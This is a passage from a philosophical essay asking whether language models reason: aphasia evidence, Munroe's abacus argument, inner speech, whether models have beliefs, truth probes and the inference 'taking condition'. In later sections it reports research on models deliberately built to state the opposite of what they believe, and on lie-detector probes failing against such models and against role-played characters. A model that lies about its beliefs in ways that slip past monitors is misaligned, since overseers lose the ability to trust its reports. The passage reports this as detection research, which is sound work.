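To test the second prediction, the researchers studied two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had large lesions in the left hemisphere and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had marked difficulty telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet on a paper version of the inductive task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. G.S. could also draw diagrams of rules he had found. On a standard matrix test, in which one chooses the missing piece of a pattern, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26, which were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the averages for their ages.

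Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a small sample. They wanted people whose language was too badly damaged to support reasoning, and such people are rare. Someone with milder aphasia might have been reasoning with whatever language remained. A more important gap is that neither man did the syllogisms, since these are in sentences. The matrix test requires induction as well as some deduction, so the researchers call for nonverbal tests of pure deduction and for tasks set in everyday contexts. They also stress that they studied adults. A child might need language to learn to reason, even if an adult can reason without it.

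Other studies seem to suggest that reasoning does depend on language. In some, people with worse aphasia also do worse at reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and that a stroke can damage both. A patient who has lost language but can still reason logically is therefore more informative than many patients who have partly lost both abilities. In other studies, a verbal task such as repeating syllables disrupts performance on a nonverbal task. Kean and colleagues argue that this shows little unless an equally difficult nonverbal task causes less disruption. Repeating syllables also mainly engages areas for articulating and perceiving speech, rather than the areas for words and grammar that reasoning in language would need.

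These replies are persuasive for abstract logic. The results make it hard to believe that all conceptual thought happens in a natural language, unless the words occur outside the brain's language network, but they don't show that nobody ever thinks in words. Kean and colleagues didn't test deliberation like that of the woman deciding about the party, which differs from solving a matrix puzzle. They also accept that words can help people offload intermediate results, though they note that digits and diagrams can too.

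People differ widely in how much inner speech they report, and some report almost none. Buckner (2025) points out in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that if reasoning required inner speech, these people couldn't reason, which is hard to believe. He cites research in which they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words but showed no significant deficit in switching between tasks. He also cites a study in which people with aphasia were slower and less accurate at tasks that required abstract thought. Inner speech seems to be one useful method among several, and people without it may count on their fingers or picture the problem.

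### Munroe's abacus

Munroe (2023) disagrees with Broome on different grounds. He is interested in words and symbols that need not be in the head. In *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, he reserves "reasoning" for a purely mental process in which a person follows rules to get from some attitudes to another, but he argues that this process is only part of how people update their beliefs.

His main example is the Japanese abacus. Its columns stand for ones, tens, hundreds and so on, from right to left. In each column, the upper bead counts for five and each of the four lower beads for one. A trained user adds by moving the beads, rather than by finding the total in her head and then recording it. Experts can also work without an abacus by imagining one and moving its beads.

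Munroe introduces two people who multiply 15 by 6. Tetsuo imagines an abacus, and Kaori uses a real one. Both judge that 5 × 6 is 30 and that 10 × 6 is 60, and both add these results with beads to get 90. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't calculate exactly with numbers above three or four unless they use a learned system of symbols, such as number words, digits or an abacus.
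2. So when Tetsuo calculates, the imagined beads and his operations on them carry his reasoning, and they establish the reasons for which he believes that the answer is 90.
3. Kaori uses the same symbols and performs the same operations, except that hers are physical.
4. So her beads and her movements also help to establish the reasons for which she believes it.

By "updating a belief", Munroe means whatever process establishes a person's reasons for holding it. Part of Kaori's process is therefore outside her mind.

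Several kinds of evidence support the claim that exact calculation needs symbols. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with few or no words for exact numbers, cannot reliably do elementary sums. English speakers perform like them on the same tests if they have to repeat someone else's speech at the same time. Verbal interference barely affects people who calculate on an imagined abacus, but tapping a rhythm disrupts them. One expert lost her "abacus in the brain" after a stroke and calculated in Japanese words until it came back.

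Munroe also relies on the finding that people with worse aphasia tend to be worse at arithmetic, to which Kean and colleagues would reply as before. They cite a study of patients with severely impaired grammar who could still do mathematics. This doesn't refute Munroe, who says that calculation needs some system of symbols, but not necessarily a spoken language. S.A. and G.S. had digits on the paper in front of them. The larger limitation is that his evidence concerns exact numbers, so it gives no reason to think that someone needs symbols to infer that platypuses are not mammals.

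The step from Tetsuo to Kaori is more doubtful. To support it, Munroe has them multiply 75 by 23. Tetsuo makes a mistake with his imagined beads, but a lapse of memory happens to shift them to the correct position, and he gets the right answer, 1,725. Kaori makes the same mistake on her real abacus, and a gust of wind happens to move the beads to the correct position while she is looking away. Munroe thinks it is clear that neither reached the answer rationally, because it doesn't result from their skill at arithmetic. If so, what happens to the beads on the table affects whether Kaori's belief is rational.

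One could reply that Kaori was lucky but still rational, since she had every reason to trust the beads when she looked back at them. She might not *know* that the answer is 1,725, just as someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, but she could still be rational to believe it. Someone who thinks that rationality depends only on what is in the mind can also say that Kaori bases her belief on what she sees, and that the beads only cause her to see it.

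Munroe answers that seeing the beads lets Kaori check how the calculation is going, but isn't one of her reasons. She wouldn't cite the position of a bead as evidence that 15 × 6 is 90, any more than someone counting silently would cite the sound of the word "thirty-two". This is plausible for a fluent user, but less plausible after an interruption, when Kaori has to trust that the beads are as she left them. Then the fact that they show a certain number does seem to be among her reasons.

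### Could a trace play the part of the beads?

Ana, who asked a model about her train, isn't using the trace as an abacus. Munroe says that people using a calculator press the buttons but don't perform the operations, so they base their beliefs on what the display shows. Ana does the same if she trusts the answer without checking it. If she checks each line, she can base her belief on the arithmetic, but then she has done it herself.

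The trace could still work as an abacus for the model. When a model writes out a long addition column by column, no single forward pass has to compute the whole total, which may exist for the first time in the text. This is close to what Kaori does with her beads. Other lines in the same trace can be more like notes. When a model writes "95 − 60 is 35", the forward pass that produces "35" has to do the subtraction, and the text only keeps the result for later.

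Similar intermediate steps are not enough, however. If Kaori watched a motorised abacus pass through the same positions as hers, she would be no better placed than someone with a calculator. Her own beads count because she moves them with skill. A trace would need to come from a comparable skill, which researchers could look for by changing the numbers in the question and planting errors. They could also create an equivalent of the gust of wind by stopping the model after it had written "1 h 15 min", changing this to "1 h 35 min" and letting it continue to 15:45. The answer would be correct, but on Munroe's account it would be as poorly founded as Kaori's.

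Kaori also starts from judgements and ends with a belief, and neither is in the beads. Munroe extends the process by which a believer changes her mind, but he doesn't show that the process can happen without a believer. So if a model has no beliefs, his argument can't show that its trace is part of how it updates them.

### Do models talk to themselves?

In *Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?*, Mann and Gregory looked for inner speech in an OpenAI model from 2022 that answered without writing a trace. They defined inner speech as linguistically structured internal representations that an agent produces and can access. Since they couldn't examine the model's workings, they asked it questions that people would probably answer by talking silently to themselves.

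Mann and Gregory tested a language model for inner speech. Some of their questions asked for only the last word of a longer answer. When asked who was the first man on the moon, the model answered "Armstrong". But for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it answered "Bells", where a person would run through the line silently and say "sleigh". It correctly answered that "dog" rhymes with "log", but it also answered that "shorten" does not rhyme with the made-up word "lorten", because the vowel in one is "o" while the vowel in the other is "o". The model's answers included the claim that it had inner speech, but Mann and Gregory concluded that accepting this would require far too generous an interpretation of the evidence.

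Their verdict concerned hidden speech in an old model. A reasoning model can do openly what they were looking for, by writing out the line from "Jingle Bells" in its trace and then answering with the last word. The trace has linguistic structure, and the model has access to it as input. Whether it is "internal" is less clear, since anyone with access to the system can read it. A closer human comparison is private speech, which is talking aloud to oneself, as young children often do. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that inner speech develops when children learn to do this silently. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, had GPT-4o do a simulated block-building task alone and compared its private speech with that of people. Similar wording is weak evidence of a similar function, though, because models learn from text that people wrote.

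Mann and Gregory's definition also requires an agent, and Buckner doubts that a language model on its own is one. He calls such models "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of millions of people with different views and knowledge. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if you delete the insult from its input, no trace of the anger remains. Developers have tried to make newer models more stable by adding hidden instructions and allowing longer inputs, but he thinks these measures probably don't solve the problem the way people do.

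He proposes instead that a language model could supply the inner speech of a larger system with its own perception, memory and goals. In one of his examples, from Google, a robot's camera system described the scene in words, a language model generated the next action, and another component reported whether it had worked, all in one running text. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the robot a hint about why it had failed, the model generated a plan to find a lighter block. These sentences did some of what Vygotsky thought a child's self-talk does, by directing attention and keeping a plan going from one action to the next.

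Buckner leaves open whether they were also steps in reasoning. The components of such a system may understand the text well enough to use its meaning. If they don't, he thinks the text could count as steps in reasoning only with the help of other components that judge what to accept, control what happens next and monitor the reasoning.

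## Do language models have beliefs that reasoning could work on?

On Broome's account, reasoning takes a system from some attitudes to others, so a system without attitudes has nothing to reason from. The trace about Ana's train is reasoning in his sense only if the model believes, or at least accepts, that the train leaves at 14:10. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and about whether to look for them in what the models write or in their activations.

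### From scepticism to full attribution

Many sceptics appeal to what developers train the models to do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because, fundamentally, it only predicts sequences. This is the redescription fallacy again, and Herrmann and Levinstein answer it with an analogy. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people hold many true beliefs. Similarly, a model may predict text better if it distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

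Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two broader sceptical arguments. One is that models often fail when a familiar task changes slightly. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon can't operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. That looks like repetition without belief. But people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the story.

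The other argument is that training on text already explains what models write, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if one explanation rules out the other. A full account of Ana's neurons wouldn't show that her belief about the timetable had nothing to do with her leaving the house. They also point out that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, while attributing a mental state to a model lets us predict how it will do on other tasks. They conclude that, as long as having a belief doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness, our habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots has some justification, though further evidence could defeat it.

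Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They argue that nothing can answer a question without beliefs and intentions, and that anything with these also has the rest of a mind. They accuse sceptics of inferring that something is "just" an X from the fact that it is an X. A van Gogh painting, for example, is pigment suspended in oil, but it is not just that. They also argue that poor performance doesn't show that a system lacks a mind, since children often give irrelevant answers or make things up.

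These are good replies to bad arguments, but the positive case depends on its first step. A sceptic can agree that ChatGPT produces the right answer but deny that it answers in the sense that requires belief. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say "ChatGPT understands" mean it literally. They may be right, but those people could still be mistaken about ChatGPT.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start instead from existing theories of mental representation. They draw five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet them all: internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Belief and desire also require dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive.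 Models' behaviour in games suggests planning, but their outputs would have to be stable enough that pursuing a goal best explains them. If Ana's model gave one arrival time when she asked politely and another when she was curt, it would be hard to say which it believed.

David Chalmers tries to avoid part of this dispute. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he introduces "generalised propositional attitudes", which are like beliefs and desires but need not belong to a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This is a useful way to study machines, but it doesn't settle whether they reason, because a system could have generalised attitudes that supply premises without being a reasoner that uses them. A thermostat's states have contents, but nothing seems right to it, and it doesn't follow rules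 in Broome's sense.

### Looking inside

You can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't collect the dollar, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, and it may not care about money. But researchers can record every number inside a model and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

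The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Millière and Buckner explain the method with a simpler property than truth, namely whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. One could test whether it represents the subject's number as follows:

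1. Run the model on many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from these activations alone, without access to the sentences.
3. Test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about number.
4. Remove or alter that information in the activations, leave everything else as it was, and let the model continue.
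5. See whether its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. If they do, the model was using the information.

Steps 4 and 5 are a causal intervention. A genuine representation must be capable of being mistaken, and an intervention can also help to show that a state is mistaken. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the activations as plural. If shifting the activations towards singular makes the model write the correct verb, the state was probably misrepresenting the subject.

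Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the method to Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. This is about the best evidence available, though later work suggests that the model assembles the board from many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb.

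A truth probe works in the same way. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, run a model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activations at the final full stop, where the model has had access to the whole sentence. In one of their models, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each layer. They subtract the average over all the training statements, which leaves a list $\tilde{h}$, and fit a list of weights $w$ such that

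$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \tilde{h}}}$$

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The list $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction.

### Why readable doesn't mean used

A probe can succeed by exploiting information that plays no part in what the model does. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, illustrates this with an analogy. If you forecast share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong, your forecasts will be accurate and will depend entirely on information from him. But he believes the opposite of what you forecast, and he buys and sells according to his own predictions. Training likewise rewards a probe for accurate output, whether or not the model uses the same information in the same way.

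Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this gap in six open-weight models. He compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developers had trained further to work as an assistant. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't use this information. Further training corrected those answers. Probes also separated human writing from AI writing well, but the models' answers often ranked the two the wrong way round, and here further training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

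So a base model could contain the information that a statement is false and still answer as if it were true. If a person did this, we might suppose they were lying or distracted. Before we could explain a model's answer that way, we would need to know whether the information affects anything else the model does. If it doesn't, there seems to be little reason to call the information a belief, and it couldn't be a premise, since a premise has to contribute to a conclusion.

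### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The model need not be right about everything, just as you can interpret a stranger's language by assuming she knows whether it's raining without assuming she understands quantum computing. We attribute beliefs to models partly to explain why they do so well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that.

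Coherence requires that the state respect logic and meaning. If a model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also handle combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Reasoning over the contents of states requires them to be coherent in this way.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for different subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our benefit. A model might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but we would have no general way to read them.

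Use requires the state to help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. In one experiment they describe, researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, replace the activations that seem to encode truth with ones that encode falsehood, and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer "False". But beliefs affect more than true-or-false judgments, so if the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" moves towards falsehood, a model should also stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Broad tests of this kind are difficult because nobody knows the overall procedure a model uses to combine what it represents with everything else.

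The four conditions would exclude most of what probes pick up, but they don't require the model to have desires, to be conscious or to have anything seem right to it. A state that met all four could supply the content and the attitude in one of Broome's premises, but the model might still not follow rules in moving from one such state to another.

### The trouble with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on negated sentences. They trained the probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on a subject left out of training. Then they changed sentences like "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy on scientific facts, where guessing would score about 50%.

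| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, they had also trained the probes on the plain versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. They tested six probes without this extra training, three on negated facts and three on negated statements about companies, and five did worse than chance. A probe would behave like this if it detected, say, that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, and ignored the "not". Such a probe would fail coherence even if it were accurate on plain statements.

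Later work suggests that the failure was partly due to the model tested. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues (2024), uses two directions instead of one, to separate truth from whether the sentence contains a negation, and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their standard for success was low, since anything better than chance counted. But when they gave a model random weights, the probes' accuracy on plain statements fell from perfect to roughly chance, so the probes weren't creating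 the pattern themselves.

Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for plain statements about cities worked almost perfectly from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, they marked almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both plain and negated statements. The early layers seem to represent something about the wording, and later layers whether the statement is true. This can't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, so the difference between the models probably matters as well.

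Another question is what such a probe should do when a model has no view. A model that has never encountered some obscure drug may have no belief about whether the drug treats malaria. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, describes a probe with a third option, "neither". They tested it with artificial statements designed to fall outside the models' knowledge, but caution that these may not be good stand-ins for real ignorance.

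Negation is no longer a good reason to deny that capable models represent truth. But simple facts about cities are an easy case. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became much less reliable when judging a statement required several steps, as with "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Many claims in a trace also require several steps to judge. The model has to work out Ana's arrival time rather than recall it, so a probe that works on "Paris is in France" may be weak evidence of whether the model believes that she arrives at 15:45.

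### Probabilities and degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that these probabilities don't directly give the model's credences. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street see a "bridging problem" between the probability of a token and a credence in a proposition, which is what a text means.

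Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The train arrives at". It could continue with "15:45", "3:45 pm" or "a quarter to four", and it has to divide its probability among them. A low probability for "15:45" may mean only that the twelve-hour clock is more common in text of that sort. Even the total for all the wordings is the probability that one of them comes next, which is different from the probability that the train arrives at that time. In a story where a passenger misreads the timetable, the wrong time may be by far the most likely continuation.

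Keeling and Street also criticise the alternatives. One can ask a model how confident it is, but its reply is also randomly sampled. One can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the size of the majority isn't a credence, because the user can make the same model look certain or undecided by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

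They think, according to Grzankowski and colleagues, that we should generally take attributions of credence to models literally. But they doubt whether any current method can measure those credences. This problem doesn't prevent models from reasoning, because it is possible to reason with full beliefs alone. It does make it risky to treat a high token probability as a sign that the model is sure of a step.

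### Logging what a system believes

Probes test for one proposition at a time, and someone has to think of the proposition first. Chalmers wants something more ambitious, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a system's computation, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. For Ana's question, part of the log might look like this:

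> Goal: work out whether Ana will be on time.
> Judgement: the journey takes 1 h 35 min.
> Judgement (credence 0.9): the train arrives at 15:45.

A complete log of a model's attitudes may be impossible. If believing something means being disposed to accept whatever obviously follows from it, anyone who believes that the train leaves at 14:10 also believes that it leaves at 14:10 or 14:11, that it leaves at 14:10 or 14:12, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. He also proposes "reason logging", which would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce. These links would matter more than the list for deciding whether models reason, since a list alone doesn't show whether one attitude was inferred from another or merely came after it.

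A trace looks like a thought log that the model writes for us. It is already in English, contains whole propositions, and sometimes includes goals and degrees of confidence. Chalmers thinks traces are only partly helpful. They can be unfaithful and can leave out important attitudes. They are also of little use for systems that work out their answers without one, because a trace written at our request would play no role in what the system does.

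Researchers who study hidden beliefs nevertheless rely on traces. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models that would state the opposite of what they believed, and checked the hidden beliefs by reading the models' traces. Lie detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. A detector that used the trace still did fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because the check had favoured beliefs that showed up in the trace. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

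### Stored, accepted or merely written

When we ask whether a model believes something, we could be asking about its weights, its activations in one conversation or the text it writes. Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes covers the first two. A person dispositionally believes that Paris is in France even when asleep, and has an occurrent attitude when actively judging that it is. He suggests that a network's weights encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations encode its occurrent ones.

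Training stores some information in a model's weights, such as that an hour has 60 minutes. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model's weights so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. That resembles a change of belief. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the edited model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would connect the two in both directions. The edit changed something closer to a one-way link from certain words to others than to a belief that the tower is in Rome.

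Other information is available only in one context. The model could not have learned from its training text when Ana's meeting starts, and the conversation doesn't change its weights. If the model treats 15:30 as the starting time throughout the conversation, we can say it accepts this in context. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others (2025) showing that adding a premise to the input can change a truth probe's output for a later statement. Othello-GPT provides stronger evidence, because its weights can't contain the position in a particular game. It has to work out the position from the moves so far, and the interventions showed that it uses the result.

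A model may accept a claim in context without believing it, as when it plays a conspiracy theorist or supposes something for the sake of argument. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. They tested whether eight existing probes would still flag the falsehoods or would follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given by the same character. So current probes may not be able to distinguish claims a model believes from claims it is only going along with.

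Finally, some things are merely written, like the arrival time of 15:25 that stays in Ana's trace after the model has moved on.

The best candidates for premises are the claims a model accepts in context. The stored fact that an hour has 60 minutes can contribute too, but only if it becomes active when the model converts 95 minutes. A written sentence can activate a premise, as Ana's note to herself might remind her of the time. This happens only if later forward passes use the sentence's content.

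Reasoning can also start from a supposition. Someone can suppose that the train is late, work out that she would miss the meeting, and conclude that *if* it is late, she will miss it. If she believed that the train was late, she could instead conclude that she will miss the meeting. Broome's marked contents capture this difference in attitude. To reason properly from a supposition, a model would have to keep track of what it is only supposing, and the results with characters show how hard it is to check from outside whether it does.

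Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs need to be, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. That could be enough for reasoning, even if the beliefs disappear when the conversation ends. Ana needs to remember the departure time only until she has worked out when she arrives, and she would still have reasoned if she forgot it a minute later. A model would need to accept 14:10 when it adds the journey time, and then accept the resulting 15:45 when it compares this with 15:30. The second acceptance is harder to establish with current methods, because Poulis and colleagues found truth probes least reliable on results the model has had to compute.

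## Are the steps in a trace inferences or learned associations?

Suppose Ana's model accepts, for the length of one conversation, that her train leaves at 14:10 and takes 1 h 35 min, and then comes to accept that the train arrives at 15:45. It may have inferred the arrival time from the other two claims, or those claims may have triggered the third by association, as the word "salt" makes people think of pepper. A causal link between premises and conclusion isn't enough for an inference, and philosophers disagree about what else it needs.

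### The taking condition

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, discusses a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, so a link can be sensitive to content without being an inference. Boghossian's explanation is that the man doesn't *take* his first thought to support his second. The lack of actual support can't be what rules out inference, because people often draw conclusions that their premises don't support, and we call that bad reasoning. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition: to infer one thing from another, you must take the first to support the second and draw the conclusion because you do.

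Inference need not be slow or deliberate. If you wake up, remember that it rained heavily all night and conclude that the streets are full of puddles, the conclusion seems to come by itself. Boghossian thinks that you still take the rain to support the conclusion, though he admits that you don't notice yourself doing so.

His main argument is about responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that occur to them or for how their visual systems work. If you draw a conclusion because you take your premises to support it, the inference is something you do, so it makes sense to hold you responsible for it. The condition would also explain why people can always put "so" or "therefore" before a conclusion they have inferred, and what is wrong with the speaker Hlobil describes, who draws a conclusion while calling the inference bad. She would be denying that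 her premises support the conclusion, even though she drew it because she took them to support it.

Boghossian gives the example of someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between. He thinks an ordinary person couldn't do this even if she were willing to be irrational, because she couldn't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. If a creature were wired so that thinking of the axioms always made it think of the theorem, by his standard it still wouldn't be inferring the theorem.

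A language model could be like that creature, with transitions that training has wired in. We can't tell from the text of its trace, because the model learned words like "so" and "therefore" from people who used them to mark inferences, and it might put them in the right places without taking one claim to support another.

### Does inference need a further judgement?

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, ask what sort of state it could be to take one's premises to support a conclusion. If it is a belief, a detective who infers from the fingerprints on the weapon that the butler did it must believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion, and her inference is rational only if that belief is rational too. But she can't observe that the fingerprints support the conclusion. She seems to have to infer it from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference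 would need a taking belief of its own, and so on without end. It is also unclear what the belief does in the inference. If it serves as another premise, she would need a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, which leads to the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise.

Boghossian has suggested that taking is an intuition instead, a conscious impression that needs no justification. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, explains why this removes only half of the problem. Combining the intuition that P supports Q with P to reach Q seems to take another inference. Boghossian answers with a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left. When it does, he plays one, apparently without reasoning from the intention. Smithies thinks the player does reason from this intention and the belief that the ball is coming to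 his left, but too fast to be conscious of it. The example doesn't seem to require either description. Smithies argues that the taking condition would exclude too much, not that it is incoherent.

A toddler who knows only a few words hears the front door open and says "Dada!" We would naturally say that she has worked out who is there, though she has no concept of one claim supporting another. An adult may go to bed wondering whether the weather forecast will make a friend cancel a bike ride, and wake up knowing that it will. Smithies argues that this knowledge depends on what the adult already knew, so the adult must have inferred it, even if nothing went through their mind. Boghossian can reply that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their reasoning. But toddlers act for reasons even though we don't hold them responsible for their actions.

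In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel adds cases in which adults can't identify their reasons. While you queue at a post office, it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so. Your judgement is still well or badly founded, depending on whether those features are good evidence of kindness. Siegel treats this kind of dependence as the hallmark of inference. If she is right, a model that couldn't correctly report why it moved from one claim to another might still have inferred the second.

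These cases carry more weight because the taking condition doesn't seem to be the only way to explain what is wrong with Hlobil's speaker. McHugh and Way point out that it is just as irrational to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Yet a belief can't require a further belief that there is a reason for it, or every belief would require infinitely many others. So a state can conflict with a negative judgement without involving the matching positive one. That seems right, and it removes much of the support for the condition. McHugh and Way distinguish Boghossian's claim from a weaker one that could still be true, which is that when you infer a conclusion, you thereby take your premises to support it. Taking would then be an aspect of inferring rather than its cause, much as it is on Broome's account.

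### A feeling that the conclusion follows

A student can understand every line of a proof and still not see why one line follows from the line before, even if a teacher has drilled her to write the next line. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* suggests that she lacks a feeling rather than a belief about logic. Psychologists have found that people have feelings about many of their own mental processes, such as certainty about a memory, and that these feelings affect whether they act or look for more information. Infants and some animals seem to monitor themselves in similar ways, though they lack concepts such as memory and accuracy.

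Shea hypothesizes that each step from one conscious thought to another comes with a feeling of how reliable that kind of step is. Modus ponens, for instance, feels smoother than modus tollens. A pattern of inference comes to feel less reliable after it has led to contradictions, failed predictions or disagreement from other people. When a step feels unreliable, the thinker is more likely to stop and check.

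This proposal avoids the regress because the feeling isn't a premise and needs no justification of its own. It only has to track reliability well enough. The premises trigger both the step and the feeling. The feeling doesn't cause the step, but it affects how confident the thinker is in the conclusion.

The evidence for Shea's claim is indirect, because most experiments on reasoning have measured how right an *answer* feels, which depends on much besides the reasoning, such as how plausible the answer is. Shea also takes no position on whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference. Even if he is right about people, a system without such feelings might still reason.

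### Does anything in a model play this role?

We can ask whether a signal in a language model's activations does the same job without knowing whether the model feels anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a related signal. They collected traces from six reasoning models on mathematical and logical problems, and cut each trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract each attempt's answer and mark it right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict this mark from the activations at the attempt's last token.

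For one model with 8 billion weights, on a standard set of mathematics problems, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations from partway through an attempt, before the model had written its answer, already carried some information about whether the answer would be right. A probe did much worse on a similar model that had not been trained on long traces.

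The models seemed to make poor use of the information. They kept working after reaching answers that a probe could already identify as right. When the researchers stopped a model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer, it used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

The signal that Zhang and colleagues found concerns whether an answer is right, whereas the feeling that Shea describes concerns whether a step is reliable. Suppose Ana's model has just written that 95 minutes is 1 h 15 min, so the train arrives at 15:25. The conversion is wrong, but the addition is right, since 14:10 plus 1 h 15 min is 15:25. A feeling of reliability should be low for the conversion and high for the addition. The signal should be low at 15:25 because the answer is wrong, even though the last step was sound. It is closer to the feeling of rightness that psychologists have measured.

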